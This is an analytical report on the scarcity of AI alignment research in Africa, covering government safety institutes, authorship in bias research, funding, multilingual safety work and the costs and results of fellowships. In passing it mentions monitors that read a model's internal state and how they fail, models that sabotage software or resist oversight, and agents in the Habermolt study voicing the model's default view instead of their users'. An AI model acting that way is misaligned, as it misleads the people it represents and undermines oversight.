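### What governments are building

African governments have begun to set up safety bodies, and these will affect which jobs exist. Kenya has been the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes since the network launched in November 2024, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Segun and colleagues report that Kenya was also the only member that had not founded an institute. Wiaterek and colleagues describe Africa as excluded from the network, which overlooks Kenya, though Kenya is only one of the continent's 54 countries.

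The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) still lists Kenya among the network's ten members, who met in Seoul this year. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that members have also agreed on practices for automated evaluations. Membership should help Kenyan officials follow how other governments test models, but it doesn't give them people to do the testing. Orembo thinks Kenya still lacks the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

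In September 2026 Thigo said Kenya would help lead work on AI safety in Africa, with a particular focus on children. *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (Capital FM Kenya, 2026) reports that Kenya was drafting a declaration with other countries, including Australia and Britain. The same month, Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). The research part would matter for alignment if it came to include fellowships or access to models that outsiders can't normally examine.

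Eswatini has gone furthest towards setting up a dedicated centre. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that the country's standards authority and the company AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October 2026. The centre will start by modernising the standards authority's own operations and training staff. Its testing laboratory is still a proposal, and it can't certify AI systems until it has validated methods, qualified people and accreditation. The centre plans to hold a summit in July 2027.

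The laboratory would check AI systems against international standards while allowing for African languages, data and infrastructure. These checks could catch many of the failures Orembo describes. They would not require anyone to work out what a network computes or to design controls for a model that resists oversight. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 and Namibia opened an AI institute in September, but both are general AI bodies (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*; Whitehead, 2026, *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*). For the next few years, a graduate who wants a government job in AI safety in Africa will probably find work on standards, child protection or policy.

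### Are Africans well represented in bias research?

If African researchers avoid alignment because they prefer to work on unfairness and other present harms, they should be easy to find in those fields. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) provide the best available test in *Whose fairness?*, a study of research on AI bias. They collected 692 papers, nearly all published since 2015, from five large databases and the main conference on fairness in computing, and followed citations to find others. They sorted the papers by hand into five subjects, the largest being general methods for measuring and reducing bias. Then they recorded where the authors worked, counting all authors and first authors separately.

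| Country of first author | Papers | Share of 692 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 337 | 48.7% |
| China | 51 | 7.4% |
| United Kingdom | 47 | 6.8% |
| Germany | 39 | 5.6% |
| India | 20 | 2.9% |
| Italy | 18 | 2.6% |

Shrestha and colleagues describe Africa, South Asia and Latin America as substantially under-represented. India had the most papers of any country in those regions, so no African country can have led more than 20 papers. The Gini coefficient was 0.78, on a scale from 0 (every country produces the same number of papers) to 1 (maximum concentration). This understates the concentration because it covers only the 52 countries that contributed something.

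An earlier study by Alberto and colleagues, cited by Shrestha and colleagues, found that 82.2% of authors writing on fairness in health AI were from high-income countries. The other 17.8% were from low- and middle-income countries, a group that includes China, India, Brazil and nearly all of Africa.

So African researchers have not left alignment to become major contributors to bias research. But a small number of papers doesn't rule out a preference for the subject, because Africa produces few AI papers of any kind. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 1.3% of AI publications, so its proportional share of the 692 papers would be nine. If the region had led 30, it would have only 4% of the total, but its activity index for bias research would be above 3, which would be good evidence that its researchers favour the subject. Shrestha and colleagues give no separate total for Africa, but their data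 are public, so anyone could count the African first authors in an afternoon.

The databases used for the sample are mostly in English and over-represent journals and conferences in rich countries. Shrestha and colleagues think wider coverage would change the size of the imbalance but probably not its direction. Their basic search also combined "bias" with "decision-making" and terms for AI. A paper on why speech recognition fails in Igbo might use neither of the first two phrases, so the search could miss work in language technology, the field where African researchers are most visible.

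A better test would extend the byline count at the three main conferences from core papers to ethics and fairness papers, then compare Africa's share of each group with its share of all papers at those conferences. The result would depend on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Ethics share ÷ overall share | Core share ÷ overall share |
|---|---|---|
| African researchers struggle to reach these conferences in any subject | About 1 | About 1 |
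| Something keeps them out of alignment in particular | About 1 | Below 1 |
| They prefer ethics and fairness to alignment | Above 1 | Below 1 |

The numbers may be too small for a clear answer. Okolo puts African researchers' share of AI conference publications at under 0.05%. If that share held at these three conferences, we would expect fewer than one of the 830 core papers to be African, so finding none would not be surprising. Finding none would be more informative if the overall share were higher.

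A preference for other safety problems can't be the whole explanation, because the Equiano Institute tried to set up an interpretability laboratory but couldn't raise the money. Turnout for AI Safety South Africa's introductory courses also shows some interest in the subject, though taking a course is weak evidence that someone wants a research career.

### How funding shapes the choice

Even if African researchers wrote a large share of ethics papers, they might not prefer the subject, since people tend to work on what gets funded. Development funders prefer useful or fair AI, and this affects which careers look sensible. The Global Center on AI Governance lists projects funded by Luminate, Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation, on subjects such as training for data protection authorities and the use of generative AI in development. One project is about "AI governance alignment", which means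 making countries' policies more alike, not aligning models.

Access to computing can also be limited to particular subjects. In February 2026 a forum organised by the Kenyan and Italian governments and the United Nations Development Programme announced computing access for 130 innovators working on climate resilience, voice AI in local languages and food security, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). A student who wanted to study deception in language models could not get GPUs through this scheme.

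Some Africans seem to have their own interest in these subjects, so foreigners aren't necessarily imposing them. At a 2025 AI summit in Kigali, African policymakers talked repeatedly about practical uses of AI in health, farming and education, according to Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs AAI*. Many researchers presumably also want to work on problems they can see around them, and funders and governments may simply agree with them.

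How research groups respond to changes in funding is better evidence of their preferences than what anyone says. Equiano moved towards policy and economic effects after its appeal for alignment funding failed. AI Safety South Africa did technical work on evaluations when Britain's AI Security Institute offered to pay for it. Two organisations are too few to settle the question, and other things changed for both of them. But they suggest that at least some African groups would do more technical safety research if more people funded it. If so, the subjects they work on now are a poor measure of what they would choose.

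### Alignment research in African languages

Some research can fit both agendas. AI developers do most of their safety training and testing in English and a few other widely used languages, and safeguards are generally weaker in languages with little training data, including many African ones. Finding out why means studying what happens inside a model, so it can be core alignment research as well as a response to harm in Africa.

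*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) sets out a research plan of this kind for students in the Global South who have little compute. The project is led from India but draws on tests in Swahili. In an earlier study, Banerjee and other researchers identified the attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between words) that contributed most to harmful answers in each language. They adjusted only those heads, about 3% of the model's parameters. The models became safer in all ten languages tested, including Swahili, and kept their general abilities.

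In another study, they corrected facts in a model in English and checked whether the corrections also worked in seven other languages. The corrections often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. Banerjee and colleagues fear that safety fixes made in English could likewise leave speakers of other languages unprotected. Said and Shock's probe results in Yoruba raise the same worry about safety monitors.

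Scalable oversight has a version of the same problem. Debate works only if a human judge can follow the argument, and existing proposals contain little about judges who read it in a second language or in translation. A team in Nairobi could run the same debates in English and Swahili and compare how often the judges chose the right answer. This would cost about as much as the $9,250 experiment with human judges, plus translation. Developers would learn something about oversight that they are unlikely to learn from staff in San Francisco, and a funder interested in African languages might also find it worthwhile.

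### Does it matter where alignment researchers work?

In much of the core research, the researcher's location doesn't affect the result. The network that learned clock arithmetic contains the same mechanism whether someone studies it in Nairobi or Berkeley. A control method that stops a model from sabotaging software should work as well for a company in Lagos as for one elsewhere. Ireri and colleagues' view that African deployments will mostly reveal general faults supports this. If this is right, a funder should support the best researchers wherever they live. Africa still matters as a source of talent, since nearly a fifth of the world's people live there.

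The argument for studying neglected languages and settings is that researchers tend to test what they know. Shrestha and colleagues found that Americans led 58.3% of papers on general methods for measuring and reducing bias, and that people in other areas then adopt these methods. Ideas about fairness that suit American conditions could spread this way to places where they don't fit. Shrestha and colleagues admit their data don't show that the methods work less well as a result. For that, they rely mainly on a separate study in Nepal, where models showed biases that tests designed elsewhere did not fully capture.

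For alignment, the argument is strong where the research depends on language or on how people use a system, and weak for most other questions. Even where it is strong, the work needs people who know the language and can tell when a fluent answer is wrong, more than it needs researchers based in Africa. Banerjee's group tested Swahili from India, while Said and Shock worked in Cape Town without independent speakers to check their translations. Such people are easier to find and cheaper to involve in Africa, though, and a researcher who speaks Hausa at home is more likely to think of testing it.

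Legitimacy is a reason to include Africans even if the results would be the same without them. Encode Justice (2025), an advocacy group, argues that if the Global South helps write international AI agreements, the agreements will seem fairer and companies will find it harder to exploit differences between countries' rules. In alignment, the legitimacy argument applies most clearly to the choice of whose intentions a model should follow. Engineers anywhere could invent a method for making a model follow a given set of values, but which values a model used by millions of Nigerians should follow is a political question, and Nigerians have a good claim to a say in it.

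This is mainly an argument for African policymakers, evaluators and members of the public to take part, and much less for African interpretability laboratories. But governments also need someone who can judge technical evidence. If a developer tells Kenya that its model is safe because a monitor reads the model's internal state, Kenyan officials need an adviser who knows how such monitors fail. Three or four people with research experience could advise one government, or several through a regional institute. Africa would need far more researchers than that to match its share of AI publications.

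## Testing the explanations against other regions and new programmes

Africa is short of money, compute, supervisors and easy travel all at once, so evidence from Africa alone can't show which shortage matters most. Other regions have only some of these shortages, and a few recent programmes in Africa have eased only one or two of them. Comparing these cases helps to separate the causes, though not completely.

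### India, Singapore and Argentina

India has about as many people as Africa and also has a low average income, yet it ranks fifth in the world for AI safety articles, with 4% of the total. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that India's yearly output grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, the fastest growth among the top ten countries. China was second, at 365%. If India's growth was steady, it published roughly 65 safety articles in 2019 and a little over 1,000 in 2024. The same method gives about 100 articles in 2019 for Japan, which now ranks tenth, so India rose from behind Japan to fifth place in a few years.

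Indian safety articles have 13 citations each on average, compared with 48 for American ones. Part of the difference is that most of the Indian articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations. The Observatory's list of the most-cited tenth of articles accounts for this by comparing articles from the same year. Only 4% of India's articles are on it, when an average country would have 10%.

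Singapore has the opposite pattern. It is not in the overall top ten for safety articles, so it published no more than Japan's 931, but 165 of its articles, or at least 17.7%, are among the most cited. Nanyang Technological University alone contributed to 75.

India's growth does not fit well with two of the explanations for Africa's small output. India's organised safety community is young, and the country should have produced little before that community existed if researchers first had to hear about safety from dedicated groups. *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, AI Safety India's announcement of its first course, describes the group as a new initiative. A network of safety organisations from the Global South launched in Delhi only in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Safety philanthropy is also unlikely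 to have paid for a thousand Indian articles in a year. Ordinary university salaries and research grants probably covered most of them.

However, these articles include work on robustness, bias and explainability, which computer scientists might do without thinking about alignment, so India's share of core alignment papers could be far below 4%. At the Delhi launch, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab still described Global South organisations as under-represented in AI safety.

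India also offers a weak test of the preference explanation. After it hosted an AI summit in early 2026, some observers concluded that the country had turned away from safety and frontier risks. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras disputes this in the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), but he co-chaired the summit's working group on safe AI and has an interest in defending the summit. The publication counts don't suggest that Indian researchers especially favour fairness research. Of the bias papers that Shrestha and colleagues collected, 2.9% had Indian first authors, whereas India's share of safety articles was 4%. The first figure counts only first authors and the second counts any author, so the difference could easily be an artefact.

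Singapore is harder to learn from because it has nearly all the proposed factors at once. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) paid fellows on its 2026 programme SGD 5,000 a month (roughly US$3,900) and covered their housing, travel and compute. Some of its mentors worked at the National University of Singapore, but others came from Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan, so even Singapore relies partly on supervisors from abroad.

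Latin America looks more like Africa. None of its countries is in either of the Observatory's top tens, not even Brazil, which has more than 200 million people and a large university system. Brazil, like South Africa or Nigeria, could have published several hundred safety articles without making the list, so its absence only shows that Africa isn't unusual in having no country there.

A six-month scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires came closer to a direct remedy. Open Philanthropy recommended $77,000 for it, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina — Research Scholarships*. The organisers, Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé, planned to match students with established researchers at the university's computer science institute. This supplies money and supervision without requiring anyone to travel, much like the route behind the two Cape Town interpretability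 papers. There seems to be no public account of what the students produced, but a funder considering a similar programme in Nairobi could look up their publications.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts | What the comparison shows | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Little output without safety grants | Fails in India, fits Singapore | Universities pay for much broad safety work |
| Compute | More output where chips are available | No clear result | Singapore has money and supervisors too |
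| Training and mentors | Influential work where senior researchers are common | Fits India and Singapore | Well-known institutions attract citations |
| Visas | Less output where refusals are common | Fails for India against South Africa in total output | India has over 20 times as many people |
| Awareness | Little output before safety groups recruit | Fails in India | Core work may still need such groups |
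| Preference | More bias research than other safety work | Fails in India | The counts use different author rules |

Adjusting for population could even reverse the visa result. American consulates refuse visitor visas to Indians more often than to South Africans, yet India publishes far more safety articles in total. If South Africa has the roughly 180 safety articles that its share of AI research would suggest, however, it publishes about three per million people, while India publishes fewer than two.

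Of the six explanations, access to training and mentors fits best. India produces many articles but few highly cited ones, as one would expect where many people can publish but few work alongside a leading group. Still, three countries are too few to separate six causes, especially when rich countries have more money, chips and professors all at once.

### A training camp in South Africa

In November 2024, Condor Camp South Africa taught 24 participants about AI safety. It gave them knowledge and contacts but no job or long-term income. The organisers asked participants before and after the camp what was preventing them from pursuing a career in AI safety, and reported the answers on Manifund.

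| Barrier | Participants naming it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 | 8 |
| Lack of contacts | 11 | 9 |
| Unclear career path | 11 | 8 |
| Funding | 5 | 10 |

One explanation is that beginners worry about learning the field, and people who have learned a bit start to wonder who will pay them. If so, surveys of beginners will understate how much money matters. But the sample is very small. Even if five people began to worry about funding and nobody stopped, a change this one-sided would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

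Eight participants, a third of the total, later applied for fellowships and other entry-level positions. All eight passed the initial screening and two got further. An initial screening is not hard to pass, but this result doesn't fit the idea that selectors reject African applicants at the start. Six participants, possibly including some of these applicants, founded safety groups at the University of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch University. Two worked on evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute through the Cape Town group.

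### The Cape Town fellowship

The three-month Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ended in April 2026, went much further. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, and what goes wrong when they don't. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme, the Cooperative AI Foundation provided money and research oversight, and the University of Cape Town hosted the closing showcase.

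More than 1,000 people applied to the Cape Town programme, according to the organisers' appeal on Manifund, and about one in 100 got in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's worldwide fellowship for doctoral students attracted 240 applications this year, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). A larger pool was to be expected for the Cape Town programme, which was open to people at any career stage and paid for flights from anywhere, according to UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025).

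The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors, including Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto. None of the eight works in Africa. Local staff managed the research day to day and gave career advice.

A place cost about $20,500. Stipends took 46% of that, accommodation 10%, research managers' salaries 9% and travel 5%. The rest went mainly on the fiscal sponsor, a reserve for unexpected costs, meals and overheads.

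The best-documented output is Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built it during the fellowship. According to *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), an agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a profile. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through open debates and joins those where it judges that it knows the user's views well enough. It writes an opinion and may propose a statement that everyone could accept. Every agent then ranks all the proposed statements, and a voting rule that compares them in pairs picks the winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the site recalculates the result.

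The site had hosted 140 debates among 159 agents when Low and colleagues analysed it. They found that opinions agents wrote unprompted were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 out of a maximum of 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. Longer user profiles didn't help. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were partly giving the language model's default view instead of the user's.

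This is a useful warning for anyone who wants an AI system to speak for them, but the evidence is limited. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, compared with 766 unprompted ones, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. Low and colleagues also acknowledge that similar wording is an imperfect sign of misrepresentation, because some users really do agree.

They also compared Habermolt's way of producing a group statement with nine others on ten debates, using two language models as judges. No method was best both at representing the agents' opinions and at giving a policymaker something definite to act on. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys's own account of the project, likens its voting process to a popularity contest that rewards bland statements. They found that getting users to come back and check their agents was at least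 as hard as representing those users faithfully. They tried weekly emails that pointed each user to the agent's most doubtful action, which is close to scalable oversight in its older sense of making good use of scarce human attention.

ICML's 2026 website lists *HABERMOLT*, but whether the paper counts as African-led is debatable. Low, the first author, gives the fellowship as an affiliation, but a three-month place in Cape Town is a very weak tie to Africa. The last author works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which is not an African institution. By July 2026 Low and Duys were both senior software engineers at Change.org, the petition website, while still describing themselves as Habermolt's founders.

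Omer Abead built a benchmark that tests whether AI agents share private information at the right times. Akash Kundu studied whether models cooperate more with models they perceive as similar to themselves, and Yves Bicker used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to study helpful dispositions. None of these projects is core alignment research. The programme's subject was cooperative AI, so these projects don't show whether a similar fellowship in interpretability would have worked.

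The fellowship also brought visiting and local researchers together at a workshop at Stellenbosch in March. The fellows presented alongside Gray Manicom, who uses interpretability methods to study how to adapt models to African settings, according to the Policy Innovation Lab. Willem Fourie and Isabel Ray presented a way of splitting a reward model, which scores a system's behaviour during training, into moral components that people can inspect. The fellowship didn't create this work, but it gave the researchers an audience. Manicom is another of the few people in Africa doing interpretability research.

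### What the fellowship can and can't show about local talent

The acceptance rate of "one in 100" depends mostly on the number of places, so it doesn't by itself show that the pool was exceptional. With 80 places, the same applicants would have had an acceptance rate of 8%, about the same as SPAR's.

The number of African fellows is also hard to interpret. The ten fellows came from eight countries, so between two and four were from South Africa and Sudan. If it was two, and 100 of the 1,000 applicants were African, then Africans were accepted at twice the average rate. If 400 were African, the rate was half the average, although with only ten places this few would be accepted by chance about 17% of the time. The organisers could settle this by publishing the number of applicants, finalists and fellows from each country. They have said that the pool included African researchers with papers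 at the main machine-learning conferences, which is encouraging, but they haven't said how many.

A programme in Africa with a worldwide intake mainly tests whether a local team can run one, and it seems this team can. Leo Hyams, the executive director, said the fellowship proved that "we run world-class programmes from Cape Town". Organisers tend to make such claims, but the mentors' names and the finished projects support this one. The programme does not show that African graduates can fill a cohort or that anyone in Africa can supervise one. It also does not show that travel was the obstacle for those who don't go to Berkeley, since a fellow from Lagos would still need a visa for South Africa.

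AI Safety South Africa's appeal gives fairly direct evidence that money limited the size of its programme that year more than a shortage of applicants or mentors did. At the time of the appeal, the organisation had funding for six fellows and the capacity for fifteen. It called the small cohort the programme's most urgent risk and said it already had excellent mentors, candidates and venues. Later support, including a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, helped raise the number to ten. Another $102,500 would have paid for the remaining five.

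PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety, helped to organise the first fellowship and is now running a larger programme, also in Cape Town. It held its own summer programme in London this year. The Cape Town programme started in November 2026 and will end in February 2027. PIBBSS planned for about 20 researchers, each with $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight.

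This fellowship accepts people from all countries but is aimed at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and most of Africa has few of them. It could therefore fill every place without admitting anyone from the continent. How much it helps local research will depend on whether the twenty experienced visitors, who will share an office in Cape Town for three months, regularly meet and teach local students.

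### Fellowships for African and Black researchers

ILINA's fellowship is a better test of local talent because it is for recent African graduates. Fellows take part remotely, apart from occasional meetings, and receive a mentor and a $5,000 scholarship, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*. They do at least 20 hours of project work a week from August to November, so the scholarship comes to about $14 an hour at most, even without counting the seminars earlier in the year.

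The program has since asked for enough to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with other fellowships on catastrophic risks from AI, and to cover some travel. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* doesn't give the number of fellows, but the platform approved the project, and its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, arranged to receive the money. If the stipend rises while the mentors, seminars and entry rules stay the same, the change will be close to an experiment. A large increase in strong technical applicants, or in the share of fellows who finish, would be good evidence that a lack of money had kept people away. A funder would learn more from even two cohorts than from another survey of African researchers' problems.

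Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) is open to Black researchers living anywhere, according to Opportunity Desk (2025), so a fellow might be from Lagos, London or Atlanta. Its plan on Manifund was for four weeks of training and eight weeks of mentored research in alignment, governance or security. Within about two months of its launch, BASE had received more than 400 expressions of interest in the fellowship and over 50 mentor applications. One of its two weekly reading sessions suited people in West and East African time zones.

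Donors were slower to respond. BASE asked for $350,950 to pay staff and 30 fellows for the first round. About a year later, Manifund's *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research* put BASE's income over the previous 12 months at roughly $15,000, or 4% of the request. BASE had still trained 20 fellows, and it opened applications for a second group with a June deadline, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026).

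The 400 forms are weak evidence of commitment because filling one in takes only a few minutes, but the fifty mentors are stronger evidence. BASE argued that funders like Coefficient Giving were unlikely to pick many of its researchers soon because they were too far away. BASE was appealing for money at the time, but the following year's income didn't prove it wrong.

BASE also wants $50,000 to teach practical alignment skills to 40 people. The budget includes $11,000 for GPU credits, or $275 per person, enough for about 100 hours on an H100. Participants in the next group could also attend sessions at FAR Labs, an office for safety researchers in Berkeley. Those in Africa would be limited to the online half, which has the exercises and teaching assistants but not the chance meetings at the office.

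### How to judge these programmes

Organisers' targets are a poor guide to whether a programme has changed African alignment research. The African Hub aims for at least six publications, more than 20 trained researchers and influence on policy in two countries, according to the UCT AI Initiative. It could reach all of these without producing anyone who works on alignment. allAfrica reports that the organisers of a pan-African AI governance programme, which has graduated 55 fellows, prefer to judge it by decisions in ministries and universities. That measure suits the programme's purpose, but it does not show whether the programme has led to technical alignment work such as interpretability papers.

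BASE set tougher targets in advance. It wanted 80% of fellows to finish, 70% to publish some written work and 60% to move on to a job, another fellowship or something similar. For a group of 20, that means 16, 14 and 12 people. There seem to be no public figures yet for the first group.

The most useful figure for understanding the African gap is the number of African fellows still working on safety a year after the programme ends, which for the Cape Town fellowship means April 2027. "Working on safety" should mean a paid post or a degree that takes up at least half the person's time, since almost anyone can claim to still be interested. The organisers should also record where each person lives. An alumnus from Khartoum with a job in London is a success for the field and for the alumnus, but doesn't add to research in Africa.

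Good fellows might have stayed in the field without any help, so a fair comparison would follow the finalists who narrowly missed a place. If eight of ten fellows and four of ten of those finalists were still working in AI safety a year later, the difference could still be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least that large in the fellows' favour about 8% of the time. Several programmes would have to pool their figures to get a clear answer, particularly about African fellows.

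Papers take longer, and two years is a reasonable time to wait because a project may need another year of work and more than one round of review. Only African-led papers should count, and a short fellowship place should not be enough to make a paper African-led. Otherwise, visitors who spend a summer in Cape Town could make local research appear to double when no new researchers are based there. Core papers should have their own column.

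Hiring one senior person could matter more than running another cohort. The fellowship's budget for research managers was about $1,850 per fellow, or $18,500 for all ten, which pays for some months of help but not a long-term job. A better sign of progress would be a lecturer or research lead with a contract of at least two years and their own students. A resident supervisor could take on new students every year, whereas the mentors for the first Cape Town fellowship could go home when it ended.

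Local funding would show whether African institutions value the work enough to keep it going. All the funders the Cooperative AI Foundation names are foreign, although the University of Cape Town contributed facilities and staff time. A permanent salary paid by the university, or a grant from South Africa's National Research Foundation, should count as stronger evidence than a one-off company gift. Foreign money that passes through an African university's bank account shouldn't count as local funding.

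### What a fellow costs in Cape Town, London and Berkeley

The published figures for Cape Town and MATS cover different things, but they make Cape Town look about half as expensive. Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800.

| Programme | Place and length | Cost per fellow | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | Cape Town, three months | $20,500 | The programme's own budget, including some overheads |
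| MATS | Berkeley or London, 12 weeks | $40,800 | One additional fellow |
| Pivotal Research | London, nine weeks | About $10,800 | Basic stipend and housing help only |
| BASE | Remote, 12 weeks part-time | $11,700 planned | Stipends, staff and a reserve |
| ILINA | Remote, seven months part-time | $5,000 | Scholarship only |

Pivotal Research in London pays a £6,000 stipend, plus £2,000 for fellows who need housing, which together come to about $1,200 a week. In Cape Town, a fellow's stipend and housing cost about $880 a week, roughly a quarter less. That saving is smaller than the comparison with MATS suggests.

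Most of the cost difference from MATS is compute. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend, compared with about $9,400 in Cape Town, and $12,000 of compute, compared with about $410. If Kidd's figure includes both, compute accounts for 57% of the $20,300 gap and stipends for 27%. That leaves about $3,100 for everything else, including housing, food and staff. A Cape Town fellowship that gave fellows enough compute for large experiments would lose more than half of its cost advantage. The gap may also be widening, since MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026) advertised $8,000 a month for compute in the autumn, twice the summer rate.

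The average cost per fellow would be a fairer comparison than the cost of one more fellow, because it includes the staff a programme needs whatever its size. Open Philanthropy recommended $23.6 million over two years for MATS, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. At 100 fellows twice a year, that is $59,000 each. This is too high for the basic twelve weeks, because the money also helps pay for extensions of up to a year. It is too low if MATS had other large donors. An older estimate in Manifund's *MATS Funding* was $35,000, excluding staff time. Cape Town's $20,500 is probably also an underestimate, since AI Safety South Africa had a separate grant for general running costs.

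Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records $1,686,290 in grants for the programme, eight times the cost of the ten places in Cape Town. If PIBBSS had about 20 fellows that summer, the number it planned for this winter, the grants came to around $84,000 per fellow, though they may have covered other costs too.

A programme's value for money also depends on how many fellows stay in the field. Kidd reports that 80% of people who went through MATS before 2025 now work on AI safety. At $40,800 a place, MATS costs $51,000 for each fellow who stays. Cape Town would match that if four of its ten fellows stayed. Both calculations include people who would have worked on safety anyway, and MATS may have more of them because it can choose from strong applicants and is close to employers.

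The Cape Town fellowship is worse value for a funder who cares specifically about African researchers. Its ten places cost about $205,000 and two to four went to people from African countries, which works out at $51,000 to $103,000 per African fellow. Sending the same people to MATS would have cost less, if they had won places and been able to travel. ILINA would spend $12,000 on each fellow's stipend, plus the cost of staff and mentors, and every fellow would be African. The Cape Town fellowship could close most of that gap at the same total cost by reserving half of its places for applicants from Africa.
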